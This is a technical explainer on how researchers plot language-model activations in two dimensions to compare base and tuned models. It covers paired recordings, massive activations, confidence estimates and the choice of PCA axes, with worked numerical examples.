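# Two-dimensional plots of model activations before and after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

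## What the plots show and what they are made from

A before-and-after activation plot is a scatter chart that compares a language model's internal state before and after a stage of training. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record some of these lists at both times, compress each list to two numbers, and plot it as a point. If the points have moved, they infer that training changed how the model represents its inputs, and if not, that the representation is mostly unchanged. Since 2025, papers on reinforcement learning, forgetting and the deletion of knowledge from models have used such plots as evidence, usually alongside accuracy scores. Here, "base model" means the model before the training stage under study, and "tuned model" means the model after it.

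### From text to activation vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks. The two main components of a layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both compute an adjustment and add it to the running list. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes this running list, the residual stream, as a channel that every component draws on and adds to. After the last layer, a model that generates text turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

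The activation vector is the list at one layer for one token. Many papers call it a hidden state. Its length depends on the model's design. Models with seven or eight billion parameters typically have vectors of 4,096 numbers, including the LLaMa-7B model that Ning and colleagues examined. Older and smaller models have shorter vectors. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied five versions of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Their vectors range from 128 to 768 numbers.

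A list of 4,096 numbers gives a position in a space with 4,096 perpendicular axes, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Researchers care about positions in this space because directions in it sometimes correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as tense or sentiment. Ning and colleagues point out that this correspondence is a hypothesis with known exceptions, but it is the main reason to expect to learn anything from geometry about what a model represents.

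The amount of data makes compression necessary. Ning and colleagues recorded vectors at six points inside each of LLaMa-7B's 32 blocks, or 192 vectors per token. They ran 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each through the model. Recording all 192 vectors for every token would give about 25 million vectors.

### How training moves the vectors

A model's activations change with every new text, but its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how each layer computes, change only during training. Most of the plots concern two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

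In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they trained the model on worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. For RL, they gave the base model just the problems and rewarded correct final answers. Both procedures compute, for each weight, a small change that would make the desired output more probable, and apply it. The activations change only because the weights that produce them change.

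A small calculation shows how. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write each layer's new weights as the old weights plus a change, W + E, for a simplified network without attention. Take only two layers and leave out the non-linear steps. The base model turns an input x into W₂W₁x, and the tuned model's output differs from that by

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x − W₂W₁x = W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x + E₂E₁x.

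The first term on the right is the change in layer one, passed through layer two's old weights. A layer's activations can therefore change even when its own weights have not, because its input has changed. The last term is the product of two changes, so it is negligible when both are small but grows quickly as they get larger. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why heavy training can do damage out of proportion to any single update.

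Huan and colleagues argue for plotting activations rather than comparing weights because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. A large update may leave the outputs unchanged, while a small one can shift the activations considerably.

### Reading a typical plot

Huan and colleagues drew one panel for each pairing of a tuned model with a benchmark. For the panel on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, they ran the problems through the base and tuned models and recorded activation vectors at every layer. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most (PC1) and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation (PC2). For each layer, they averaged the positions along PC1 and PC2 over all the problems.

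Each point in the panel represents one layer of one model, and its colour shows which model. The horizontal axis shows how far the layer's average has moved along PC1 from the base model's value, so the base model's points all sit at zero. The vertical axis shows the layer's average position along PC2. A number on the panel gives the distance between the centroids, or mean positions, of the base points and the tuned points. The authors wanted to know whether a model trained only on mathematics still represents other kinds of text as it did before, and they took the short distances after RL as a sign that it largely does.

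In other plots, each point represents one text or one token, and the points form two clouds, with a different colour for each model. An arrow usually runs from an input's position in the base model to its position in the tuned model, or from the base cloud's centroid to the tuned cloud's. The centroid arrow is a two-dimensional view of the shift vector, which is the tuned model's centroid minus the base model's in the full space. Some plots replace the arrow with a trail that shows the position at each of several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) during training.

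The axes need more careful reading than the points. PC1 has no name or unit that means anything outside the plot. It is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the vector, and the weights depend on which vectors were analyzed, so a point far to the right is not "more mathematical" than one on the left. Scales also differ between plots. When Zhou and Srikumar plotted how the centroids of different word classes moved during fine-tuning, the horizontal axis ran from −1 to 3 for BERT's second layer and from −12 to 13 for its twelfth. A reader who ignored the tick marks would mistake a small movement for a large one.

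Other plots show whether the points have changed position relative to one another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained image models to match human judgements of similarity and plotted one model's representations before and after. Object categories that overlapped before training formed separate groups afterwards. This grouping would be evidence of a change even if the centre of the whole cloud had not moved.

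### Why base and tuned coordinates line up

Plotting two models on the same axes assumes that the 300th number in one model's activation vector plays the same role as the 300th number in the other's. This assumption is well founded for a base model and its tuned descendant because training starts from the base model's own weights. The two models therefore produce identical activations before the first update, and each update then changes the weights a little. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes fine-tuning as small weight changes that leave most of what the model had already encoded in place.

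Two models that start from different random weights share no such origin, and nothing pushes their training runs towards the same order of coordinates. The order doesn't affect a transformer's behaviour. If someone swapped the 5th and 900th numbers in every activation vector of a finished transformer, and made the matching swap in every matrix that uses or produces those vectors, the model's outputs would be exactly the same. Two separately trained models could therefore compute the same thing but appear far apart when plotted on common axes. If their vectors have different numbers of coordinates, the models have no common axes. Even within a single model, van Aken and colleagues interpreted only the distances between vectors, because positions in the model's space have no fixed meaning.

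*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) tested how well the coordinates still match after fine-tuning. The study trained small classifiers to recognise a word's semantic class from the vectors of untuned BERT, then applied them unchanged to the vectors of fine-tuned BERT. For comparison, it also trained new classifiers on the fine-tuned vectors. Fine-tuning strongly affected the top layers, and the effect was larger when measured with the old classifiers. Part of the change near the output was therefore a change in where the vectors held the information. Plotting both models on the same axes is justified because the tuned model starts from the untuned one, but it is less justified for the upper layers and, presumably, after longer training.

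Comparing the similarities between inputs within each model avoids this problem, and also works for unrelated models. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) took 5,000 tokens and computed how similar each token's vector was to every other's, first within the base model and then within the tuned model. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. This method compares which inputs lie near each other, so it doesn't depend on the models' coordinates. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that this pattern, too, was dissimilar across image models trained with different objectives.

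### Where the plots come from

Two-dimensional maps of a network's activations are older than large language models. Mnih and colleagues published one in *Nature* on 26 February 2015, in the paper on Atari video games that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presents. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to map the last hidden layer of a network that had learned the games through reinforcement learning. The map showed only the trained network, without an earlier version for comparison. Later work on BERT compared models before and after fine-tuning. In 2019 van Aken and colleagues drew PCA plots of the tokens in a question, layer by layer, in BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions, but they used classifiers to compare these models with untuned BERT. A year later, Merchant and colleagues also relied mostly on classifiers and similarity scores. In 2021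 Zhou and Srikumar plotted the movement during fine-tuning, using PCA to project the paths of the centroids of three word classes. In the last layer the centroids started close together and moved apart, while in the first layer they followed almost the same path.

The current series of these studies on large language models began in 2025. In January, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tracked the leading principal component of each layer's activations across successive training tasks. In May, Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and in July Huan and colleagues applied it to RL and SFT. The last two papers are not independent, since Xiaoyu Xu, first author of the unlearning paper, also carried out the PCA analysis for Huan and colleagues. The central measurement in these papers is the size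 of the shift, and a small shift is consistent with two interpretations. Huan and colleagues take it to mean that the features are stable. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* takes it to mean that the features changed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the original ones, so the old representation may survive and be recoverable.

### The choices behind a plot

Making such a plot involves six decisions, each of which limits what the plot can show. The first is which text to run through the model. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly changed BERT's vectors for sentences like those in the training data and changed them much less for other sentences, so the choice of text alone can determine whether the plot shows a large or small movement. Xu and colleagues took measurements on text the model was meant to forget, text it was meant to keep, and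 unrelated text, to distinguish targeted forgetting from general damage to the model's representations.

A sentence yields one vector per token, so the maker of the plot must also pick one position or average over several. Ning and colleagues found that vectors at the first position are far longer than the rest in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, so a few of them can hide the structure among all the others. The choice of layer matters too, since most of the BERT studies found large changes near the top of the network and slight ones near the bottom.

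The fourth decision is which axes to use. Xu and colleagues used the original model's first two principal components and plotted every later version of the model on them. Van Aken and colleagues tried three dimensionality reduction methods and presented PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters. That is a reasonable way to get a readable plot, but it means the clusters look distinct partly because the method was chosen for that.

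The maker then has to summarize the movement, and summaries that sound alike can disagree. Suppose a model has two layers, and one moves 10 units to the right along PC1 while the other moves 10 units to the left. Huan and colleagues average the positions over layers and then measure the distance, which gives zero. Xu and colleagues measure the distance at each layer and then average those distances, which gives 10.

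The last decision is what to check the plot against. Van Aken and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm to confirm that the groups in their two-dimensional plots matched the distribution in the original space. Huan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to each next token, which involves no projection.

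## Collecting comparable activations from the two models

A movement between the two models' clouds of points is evidence about training only if the two recordings differ in nothing else. Researchers therefore aim for paired activations, which are vectors from both models for the same text, token position and layer. Subtracting the base model's vector from the tuned model's gives a difference vector for each prompt, and the average of these is the shift vector.

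Pairing activations by prompt also makes the estimate of the average shift between the models more precise. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1 across prompts in each model, and the two models' values have a correlation of 0.99. The paired differences then have variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. If the models were run on separate sets of prompts, the variance would be 2, and a researcher would need 100 times as many prompts to estimate the shift with the same precision.

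### Feeding both models the same tokens

A tokenizer splits each prompt into tokens and converts them into a list of numbers. It is safest to tokenize each prompt once, save the numbers, and feed them to both models. Using each model's default settings is riskier because the tuned model may come with a chat template, which adds special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and researchers often run base models without one. If only the tuned model gets the template, the two models receive different text, and the plot will show a shift even if their weights are identical.

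Applying the chat template to both models gives them the same input, but a base model that rarely saw the template's markers in training may produce unusual activations. Recording activations from both models with and without the template shows how much the result depends on it.

Both models then process the tokens while the software copies vectors at chosen places. Those places must match exactly in both models, since the output of an attention component before it joins the residual stream is a different quantity from the stream afterwards. When prompts of different lengths go through a model together, the software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, so the last position in the array may not hold the last token of the prompt.

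*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tests a method for removing personas such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from a Llama model, and it collected comparable activations from the original and edited models. For each of five personas, the study used 250 prompts that target the persona and 250 matched counterparts. Every prompt included the marker that opens the assistant's turn but no answer. The study recorded the residual stream at the final non-padding token, using the same layer and capture point before and after the edit. This gave 5,000 vectors.

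An easy way to check the procedure for mistakes is to load the base model's weights in place of the tuned model's and run the whole recording again. The two sets of vectors should agree apart from rounding error. Any larger difference comes from the recording procedure.

### Last token or average

Storing vectors for every token position takes a lot of space. The roughly 25 million vectors in Ning and colleagues' LLaMa-7B recording would fill about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They compressed each vector from 4,096 numbers to 512 before plotting, and kept the full vectors for measuring lengths. A common way to save space is to keep one vector per prompt, either the last token's or an average over all tokens.

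In a model that generates text, each token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared using the last token's vector with averaging the vectors across tokens. It measured how well simple linear scores separated rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. On the scale used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a score based on the difference between the two groups' means, both methods reached about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers, but the last token generally did better in deeper layers, at around 0.8. Results from averages also fluctuated from layer to layer on the longer Reddit texts. This is evidence about where one property is easiest to read, and the better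 position for detecting a training effect could be different.

The last token has its own weakness, because its vector is also used to predict the next word. If a model learns during tuning to open every answer with "Okay", its activations at this position can shift on every prompt, even if it represents the content of the prompts as before. An average over tokens is less affected, but it mixes informative tokens with uninformative ones and changes with the number of tokens. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares several variants of SFT, uses one pooled vector per prompt. It measures the centroid's movement in the full space and uses the PCA plane only for display.

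### Text that the tuned model wrote itself

Prompts are the easiest text to hold constant. Xu and colleagues ran the original and updated models over the same inputs, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations at the last token of each query to compare models after SFT and RL. But a prompt-only recording stops before the model generates any reasoning, so it might show little of RL's effect if RL mainly changed how the model works through a problem.

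Recording the answers brings in a confound. Let y_B be the base model's answer and y_T the tuned model's, and let h_B(y) and h_T(y) be the average vectors of the two models when they read a text y. A plot in which each model reads its own answer shows h_T(y_T) − h_B(y_B), which splits into two parts:

h_T(y_T) − h_B(y_B) = [h_T(y_T) − h_B(y_T)] + [h_B(y_T) − h_B(y_B)].

The first bracket measures a change in representation, because it compares the two models on the same text. The second compares two texts in one unchanged model, and it would be large for any two texts that differ in length, format or vocabulary. The tokens of the two texts also can't be paired, because the 200th token of one answer has no counterpart in the other.

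SFT also changes what a model writes, but the confound matters most for RL. RL trains the model on its own answers, so those answers are the natural text to record activations on, and the change in representation may be so small that a change in text outweighs it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed one model through 13 checkpoints of RL. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and measured how much each feature's average activation changed from the base model. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and the features that grew were mostly for formatting and the scaffolding of reasoning.

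The meaning of those numbers depends on which text the models read. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on formatting tokens and 0 on all others. If 4% of the base model's tokens are formatting and RL raises this to 10%, the feature's average over each model's own answers rises by 0.06, as much as the largest change in the study, even though both models compute the same value for any given token. If all the checkpoints read one fixed set of texts, the same rise would have to come from changes in the weights.

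Recording both models' activations on both answers, which takes four recordings, separates the two parts. The representation change can then be measured on both y_T and y_B. The two results may differ, since training can change how a model processes text in its new style without changing how it processes text in its old style. A plot based on only one set of answers should identify which model wrote them.

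Huan and colleagues did part of this with output probabilities. They had each tuned model write an answer, gave that answer to the base model to read, and measured how far each token's rank among the candidate next tokens differed between the two models. On one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank for the RL model and 390 for an SFT model. Longer answers tend to produce higher counts, so the average rank change is a fairer comparison. It was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for one of the SFT models. Because the tuned model and the base model were compared on the same text, the differences in rank come from the models, although each tuned model was judged on a different answer.

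### Very large activations

Even perfectly paired recordings can give a misleading plot, because a few numbers in a transformer's activation vectors are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a number a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, compared with a median size of about 0.2. Massive activations emerge suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

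Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them as constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their average values, mean accuracy on a set of benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. When they set them to zero, it fell to 36.75%. Newer models also have massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the vector of a token with a massive activation barely changes in direction or size across inputs or later layers.

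An activation that varies little relative to its average can still dominate a plot. The largest activation had a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of its average, and so a variance of almost 20,000. An activation of median size had a standard deviation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09.

PCA's axes follow variance, so a single high-variance coordinate can take over an axis. For example, if activations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 10,000 and the rest with variance 1, the large coordinate accounts for 10,000/14,095, or 71%, of the total variance. A unit-length direction with weight c on this coordinate has variance 10,000c² + (1 − c²), which is greatest at c = 1, so PC1 is that coordinate alone. PC2 adds only 0.007%. The plot therefore explains 71% of the variance, but its horizontal axis shows only one of the 4,096 coordinates. If training moved each of the other coordinates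 by 0.5, the centroid would move 32 units in the full space but not at all along PC1.

Massive activations also make mismatched tokens more harmful. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B normally has its massive activation at the first full stop, but that putting a start-of-sequence token in front of the text moves the activation to the start. If only one recording includes that token, the vectors at the full stop will differ enormously for reasons unrelated to training.

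Averaging activations over tokens can cause the same problem. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's value of 2,557 in one coordinate adds about 128 to the average over a 20-token prompt and 64 to the average over a 40-token prompt. Adding a 20-token chat template to a 20-token prompt for only one model would therefore shift that model's average in this coordinate by about 64, from the first token alone.

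Some published shifts are so large that massive activations may have contributed to them. Huan and colleagues report average PCA shifts on non-reasoning tasks of 5,486 for OpenThinker2-7B and 206 for S1.1-7B, both SFT models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An RL model of the same size, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, has a shift of 0.6. Differences in training or a change in a few huge coordinates could explain the gap. Repeating the calculation without those coordinates would show whether they are responsible.

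### What each remedy removes

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token, as Ning and colleagues often do. When they gave LLaMa-7B each token in its vocabulary as the only input, the great majority produced very long vectors, so the problem comes from the position more than from any special start marker. Dropping the token also discards any effect training had on it, but this loss is usually small. Dropping only the first token isn't enough in some models, such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, which also have massive activations at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", a pattern that *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes as typical of tokens with little meaning. Plotting vector length against position shows which tokens to exclude.

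Outlier features are a separate problem. They are coordinates that are large at many tokens, so removing a few tokens doesn't eliminate them. Sun and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations.

Scaling each vector to unit length (dividing it by its length) stops long vectors from outweighing short ones. It removes information about length, so if training made every vector 20% longer without changing its direction, the plot would show no change. Large coordinates within a vector stay large relative to the rest. Scaling can also make unchanged coordinates appear to change. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, and training reduces only the large one, to 80. The vector's length falls from 118.7 to 102.4, so after scaling, each of the other coordinates is 16% larger than it was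 before training.

Standardising corrects for large coordinates by subtracting a mean m from each coordinate and dividing by a standard deviation s, so that h becomes (h − m)/s. Both models should use the same m and s, computed from the base model or from the pooled data. Centring each model's vectors on their own mean puts both centroids at zero and removes the shift between them. *LLM Persona Unlearning* avoids this by centring all 5,000 vectors together.

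Standardising removes the natural differences in scale between coordinates, some of which may matter to the model. In the example above, every coordinate would end up with 1/4,096 of the variance, and PC1 would have no preferred direction. Standardising can also exaggerate small shifts in coordinates that hardly vary. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the base model and training moves it by 0.1, it moves 10 units in the standardised plot. Every remedy slightly changes what the plot shows, so it's worth drawing it with raw vectors and again with at least one remedy. A shift that appears in only one version needs an explanation before it can support a claim about training.

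### How many prompts, and how certain the centroid is

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the paired differences vary. If their standard deviation along an axis is s, the standard error of the centroid shift from n independent prompts is s/√n. A 95% confidence interval of ±w therefore needs about (1.96s/w)² prompts, or about 384 when s = 10 and w = 1. A pilot run of 50 prompts gives a usable estimate of s, and a few hundred prompts per category of text is a reasonable starting point.

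Distances in the full space need more care, because random error adds up over thousands of coordinates. On average, the squared length of the measured shift equals the true squared length plus the sum of s²/n over all coordinates. Suppose training changes individual vectors without moving the true centroid, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The measured shift would still be about 6.4 units long with 100 prompts and about 2 units long with 1,000.

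Resampling shows the uncertainty in the shift between centroids without a formula. Each repetition draws n prompts at random from the original n, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each prompt's base and tuned vectors together, recomputes both centroids, and plots the shift on the same axes. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the arrowheads shows how much the shift depends on which prompts were sampled. If that spread includes zero, the original arrow isn't good evidence of a shift.

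Resampling should use the units that were chosen independently. Ning and colleagues' LLaMa recording has 131,072 token positions but only 64 passages, and neighbouring tokens in a passage share most of their context. Whole passages should therefore be resampled, because resampling individual tokens would make the centroid look far more certain than it is. Similarly, rewordings of one question should be resampled together. Resampling accounts only for the choice of text, and a second training run could put the centroid somewhere else.

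Published practice is uneven. Cheng and colleagues give 95% intervals for accuracy, based on three training runs, but they draw centroids without intervals and give the number of queries only as N. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) used seven prompts on the base model and two fine-tuned versions, and took the last-layer activation at the last token. A simple classifier, tested each time on a prompt it hadn't seen, correctly identified which model produced each of the 21 vectors. This is fair evidence that the models' activations differ on prompts like these, but seven prompts are too few to show much about how far the centroid would move on others.

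## Choosing the two axes with principal component analysis

Once a researcher has both models' vectors, the next choice is which two directions of the full space to plot. The same vectors can show a large shift on one pair of axes and none on another. An example small enough to check by hand shows how. Take a model whose activation vectors have three numbers, and run four prompts through it. The base model's vectors are

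(4, 0, 0), (−4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

The tuned model's vectors are the same, except that the third number is 3 instead of 0. Every vector has moved by the shift vector d = (0, 0, 3), which has length 3.

### How PCA finds its axes

PCA starts from a table with one row per vector. It first subtracts the mean vector m from every row, so that the data is centred at zero. The base vectors already average to zero, so this step changes nothing here.

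The second step computes the covariance matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over the centred vectors, of coordinate i times coordinate j. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates. For the base vectors, these are (16 + 16)/4 = 8, (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and 0, and all other entries are zero. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which rescales every entry equally and leaves the axes unchanged.

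The third step finds the directions. The variance along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu, and at its maximum u satisfies

Cu = λu.

A direction that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction. PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2, which is perpendicular to PC1, is the eigenvector with the next largest. In the example, PC1 is the first coordinate and PC2 is the second.

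The last step projects each vector x onto the two directions, giving it the horizontal coordinate u₁·(x − m) and the vertical coordinate u₂·(x − m). The explained variance is the sum of the two leading eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For the base vectors, it is 8.5/8.5, or 100%.

Projection is linear, so projecting a centroid gives the same position as projecting every vector and averaging the results. The axes themselves, however, depend on whether the vectors are averaged before PCA. Ning and colleagues computed many of their axes from all the individual vectors and then projected averages onto them, which kept the plots readable. If they had computed the axes from the averages, variation among individual texts would not have influenced the directions. In the extreme case, PCA on just two points, the base centroid and the tuned centroid, always puts PC1 along the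 line between them.

### Flipped signs and unstable axes

If u satisfies the eigenvector equation, so does −u, and the variance along both is the same. The sign the software returns is arbitrary, so two programs can produce mirror-image plots of the same data. This is harmless within one plot, because flipping an axis changes no distances, but it becomes a problem when someone combines positions on separately computed axes.

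Cheng and colleagues ran a new PCA for each layer, then drew every layer's shift as a point in one panel, with a larger marker for the centroid of the shifts. If training moves two neighbouring layers by 5 units in the same direction, but PC1 happens to have opposite signs in the two layers, the panel shows shifts of +5 and −5, which average to zero. Cheng and colleagues describe no rule for choosing signs. One workable rule is to flip a layer's PC1 whenever its dot product with the previous layer's PC1 is negative, but this only helps if the two directions lie close to the same line. Otherwise, comparing the lengths of the shifts is safer than averaging their positions.

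If PC1 and PC2 have nearly equal eigenvalues, a slightly different sample of prompts can rotate them within their plane. This turns the plot but leaves the distances in it about the same. If PC2 and PC3 have nearly equal eigenvalues, the plane itself can change, and the plot can then show a different part of the shift.

The size of this effect depends on the gap between the variances. For two directions with variances a and b and a covariance c between them, the axes turn through an angle θ given by

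tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b).

If PC2 and PC3 have variances of 0.51 and 0.49, and chance differences among the prompts add a covariance of 0.05 between them, the axes rotate by 39 degrees. With variances of 2.25 and 0.5, the same covariance rotates them by less than 2 degrees.

A list of the first five or ten eigenvalues is enough to show when this problem is likely, and recomputing the axes on resampled prompts shows how far they move. Plotting components beyond the first two also helps. Ning and colleagues kept six and plotted all 15 pairs. The pattern made by a token's position in the text was visible in every pair for GPT-2, but for LLaMa it was clear among the early components and gone by the last ones. A plot of PC1 and PC2 alone would not have shown this difference.

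### Computing the axes from the base model

In a base fit, the researcher computes the principal components from the base model's vectors only, then subtracts the base mean from both models' vectors and projects them onto the same two axes. The plot shows the part of the shift that lies in the plane of the base model's PC1 and PC2.

In the example, that plane contains the first two coordinates and the shift lies entirely in the third. Each tuned point lands exactly on its base point, so the plot shows a shift of 0 even though the plane captures 100% of the base variance. That percentage measures only how well the plane represents the base activations, so it would still be 100% if training had moved every vector by 3,000 units instead of 3. A plane fitted to the base activations can also miss new variation. If training had spread the tuned points widely along the third coordinate without moving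 their centroid, the plot would still show no change.

When PCA is fit only on the base model's activations, the axes don't depend on the tuned model, so a researcher can add another tuned model or a later checkpoint without redrawing the earlier points. Ning and colleagues recommend reusing a computed PCA and the same axis limits when the differences between conditions are subtle.

Cheng and colleagues used a base fit to explain why one training recipe generalised better than another. Their questions required a small model to recall facts from its weights, use facts in the prompt, or do both. After SFT on the first two skills separately, the shifts for recall questions and prompt questions went in distinct directions. After SFT on only the combined questions, the shifts for all three types stayed close together near the origin. They interpret the distinct directions as a separation of the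 two skills and the clustering near the origin as entanglement.

The plot supports that interpretation less than it seems to. Its points are shifts, so a tight cluster means that the three types of question moved by similar, small amounts. The model could still represent them in three widely separated places, as it may have done before training. The plot also shows only the part of each shift that lies in the reference model's leading plane, and in describing their method, Cheng and colleagues do not report how much variance that plane explains. They do not specify whether one PCA covered all three types of question. If each type had its own, the directions of their shifts would not be comparable.

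### Pooling the two models

In a joint fit, PCA sees the vectors of both models together, centred on their common mean. With equal numbers of vectors, the common mean lies halfway between the two centroids. Every base vector's deviation from it therefore includes −d/2, and every tuned vector's deviation includes +d/2. Averaging the products gives the joint covariance

(S_A + S_B)/2 + ddᵀ/4,

where S_A and S_B are the covariance matrices of the base and tuned models, each around its own centroid, and ddᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. The first term is the variation among prompts within a model. The second is the variation that comes from the difference between the models.

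In the example, S_A and S_B both have variances of 8, 0.5 and 0, and the shift adds 9/4 = 2.25 to the variance of the third coordinate, so the joint variances are 8, 0.5 and 2.25. PC1 is still the first coordinate, but PC2 is now the third, and the plot shows the whole shift of 3. The two components explain 10.25/10.75, or 95.3%, of the joint variance. The other 4.7% is variance in the second coordinate, which the plot leaves out, so the third and fourth prompts, which differ only in that coordinate, land on the same point.

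The shift becomes a plotted axis when it adds more variance than one of the two directions that would otherwise be plotted. Here that happens when |d|²/4 exceeds 0.5, at a length of about 1.41. A shift of length 1.4 would not appear in the plot at all, while one of length 1.5 would appear in full. Above a length of about 5.66, |d|²/4 exceeds 8 and the shift becomes PC1. The change is this abrupt only because the shift is perpendicular to all the variation among prompts. When the shift overlaps with that variation, the plot usually shows part of it, and that part grows gradually as the shift gets longer.

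Unequal sample sizes shrink the second term. If a fraction p of the pooled vectors comes from the base model and q from the tuned model, the term becomes pq·ddᵀ, and pq reaches its maximum of one quarter when the samples are equal. With 95% base vectors and 5% tuned vectors, the shift in the example adds 0.0475 × 9 = 0.43. This is less than the second coordinate's variance of 0.5, so the shift disappears from the plot. Using the same prompts for both models avoids this.

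In a space with thousands of dimensions, small changes in many coordinates easily add up to a shift large enough to set the leading axis. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1 and training moves each of them by 0.5. The shift is 32 units long and adds 256 to the variance along its direction, while every other direction keeps a variance of 1. PC1 of the joint fit therefore lies along the shift, and the plot shows two clouds 32 standard deviations apart. In a base fit, all directions have equal variance, so the axes are arbitrary, and a typical plane would show a shift of about 0.7. Both plots are correct. The joint fit shows that the models are easy to tell apart, even though the activations moved little along any one axis of the base fit.

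Pooling more than two models makes each one's apparent shift depend on the others. For each benchmark, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* pools a base model and four models tuned from it by different methods. It subtracts the common mean from all their vectors and draws an arrow from the base centroid to each tuned centroid. The model tuned with the paper's own method has one of the shortest arrows in most panels. The model tuned with dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that scales each token's update by its probability, often has the longest.

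If one model has moved far, the plot can hide a smaller movement by another. To extend the example, suppose five models share the same variation among prompts. One has moved by 3 along the third coordinate, another has moved by 10 along a fourth, and the other three have not moved. The larger movement adds 16 to the variance, so PC1 now mostly follows the fourth coordinate, and PC2 follows the first coordinate, which has a variance of 8. The visible shift of the model that moved by 3 shrinks to about 0.24. A joint fit of only that model and the base model would show the full shift. The comparison in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* avoids this problem because it measures drift as distance in the full space.

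### Giving each model its own axes

When PCA is fitted separately to each model, each has its own mean and principal components. Subtracting those means removes the shift between the models, so in the example the two plots are identical apart from possible axis flips.

Separate fits also hide rotations. Suppose training turned the base vectors into (0, 4, 0), (0, −4, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first vector has moved by about 5.7 units, and the first coordinate, which used to vary more than the second, now varies less. But PCA on the tuned vectors makes the second coordinate PC1, so the four points appear in the same places on the plot as before.

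Fitting the axes separately for each model is useful when the question is how the activations are arranged. A researcher who wants to know whether a tuned model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may not care where in the space it does so, and each model's own axes give its main pattern the best chance of being visible. The plots can then be compared only on features that flips and rotations don't change, such as the gap between groups relative to their spread. An arrow from a point in one plot to its counterpart in the other has no meaning, because the two plots have different axes.

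### Drawing one axis along the shift

The fourth option guarantees the shift is visible. The horizontal axis is the direction of the shift vector, d/|d|. For the vertical axis, the researcher removes each vector's component along that direction and takes the leading principal component of what remains. In the example, the horizontal axis is the third coordinate, the vertical axis is the first, and the plot shows the shift of 3.

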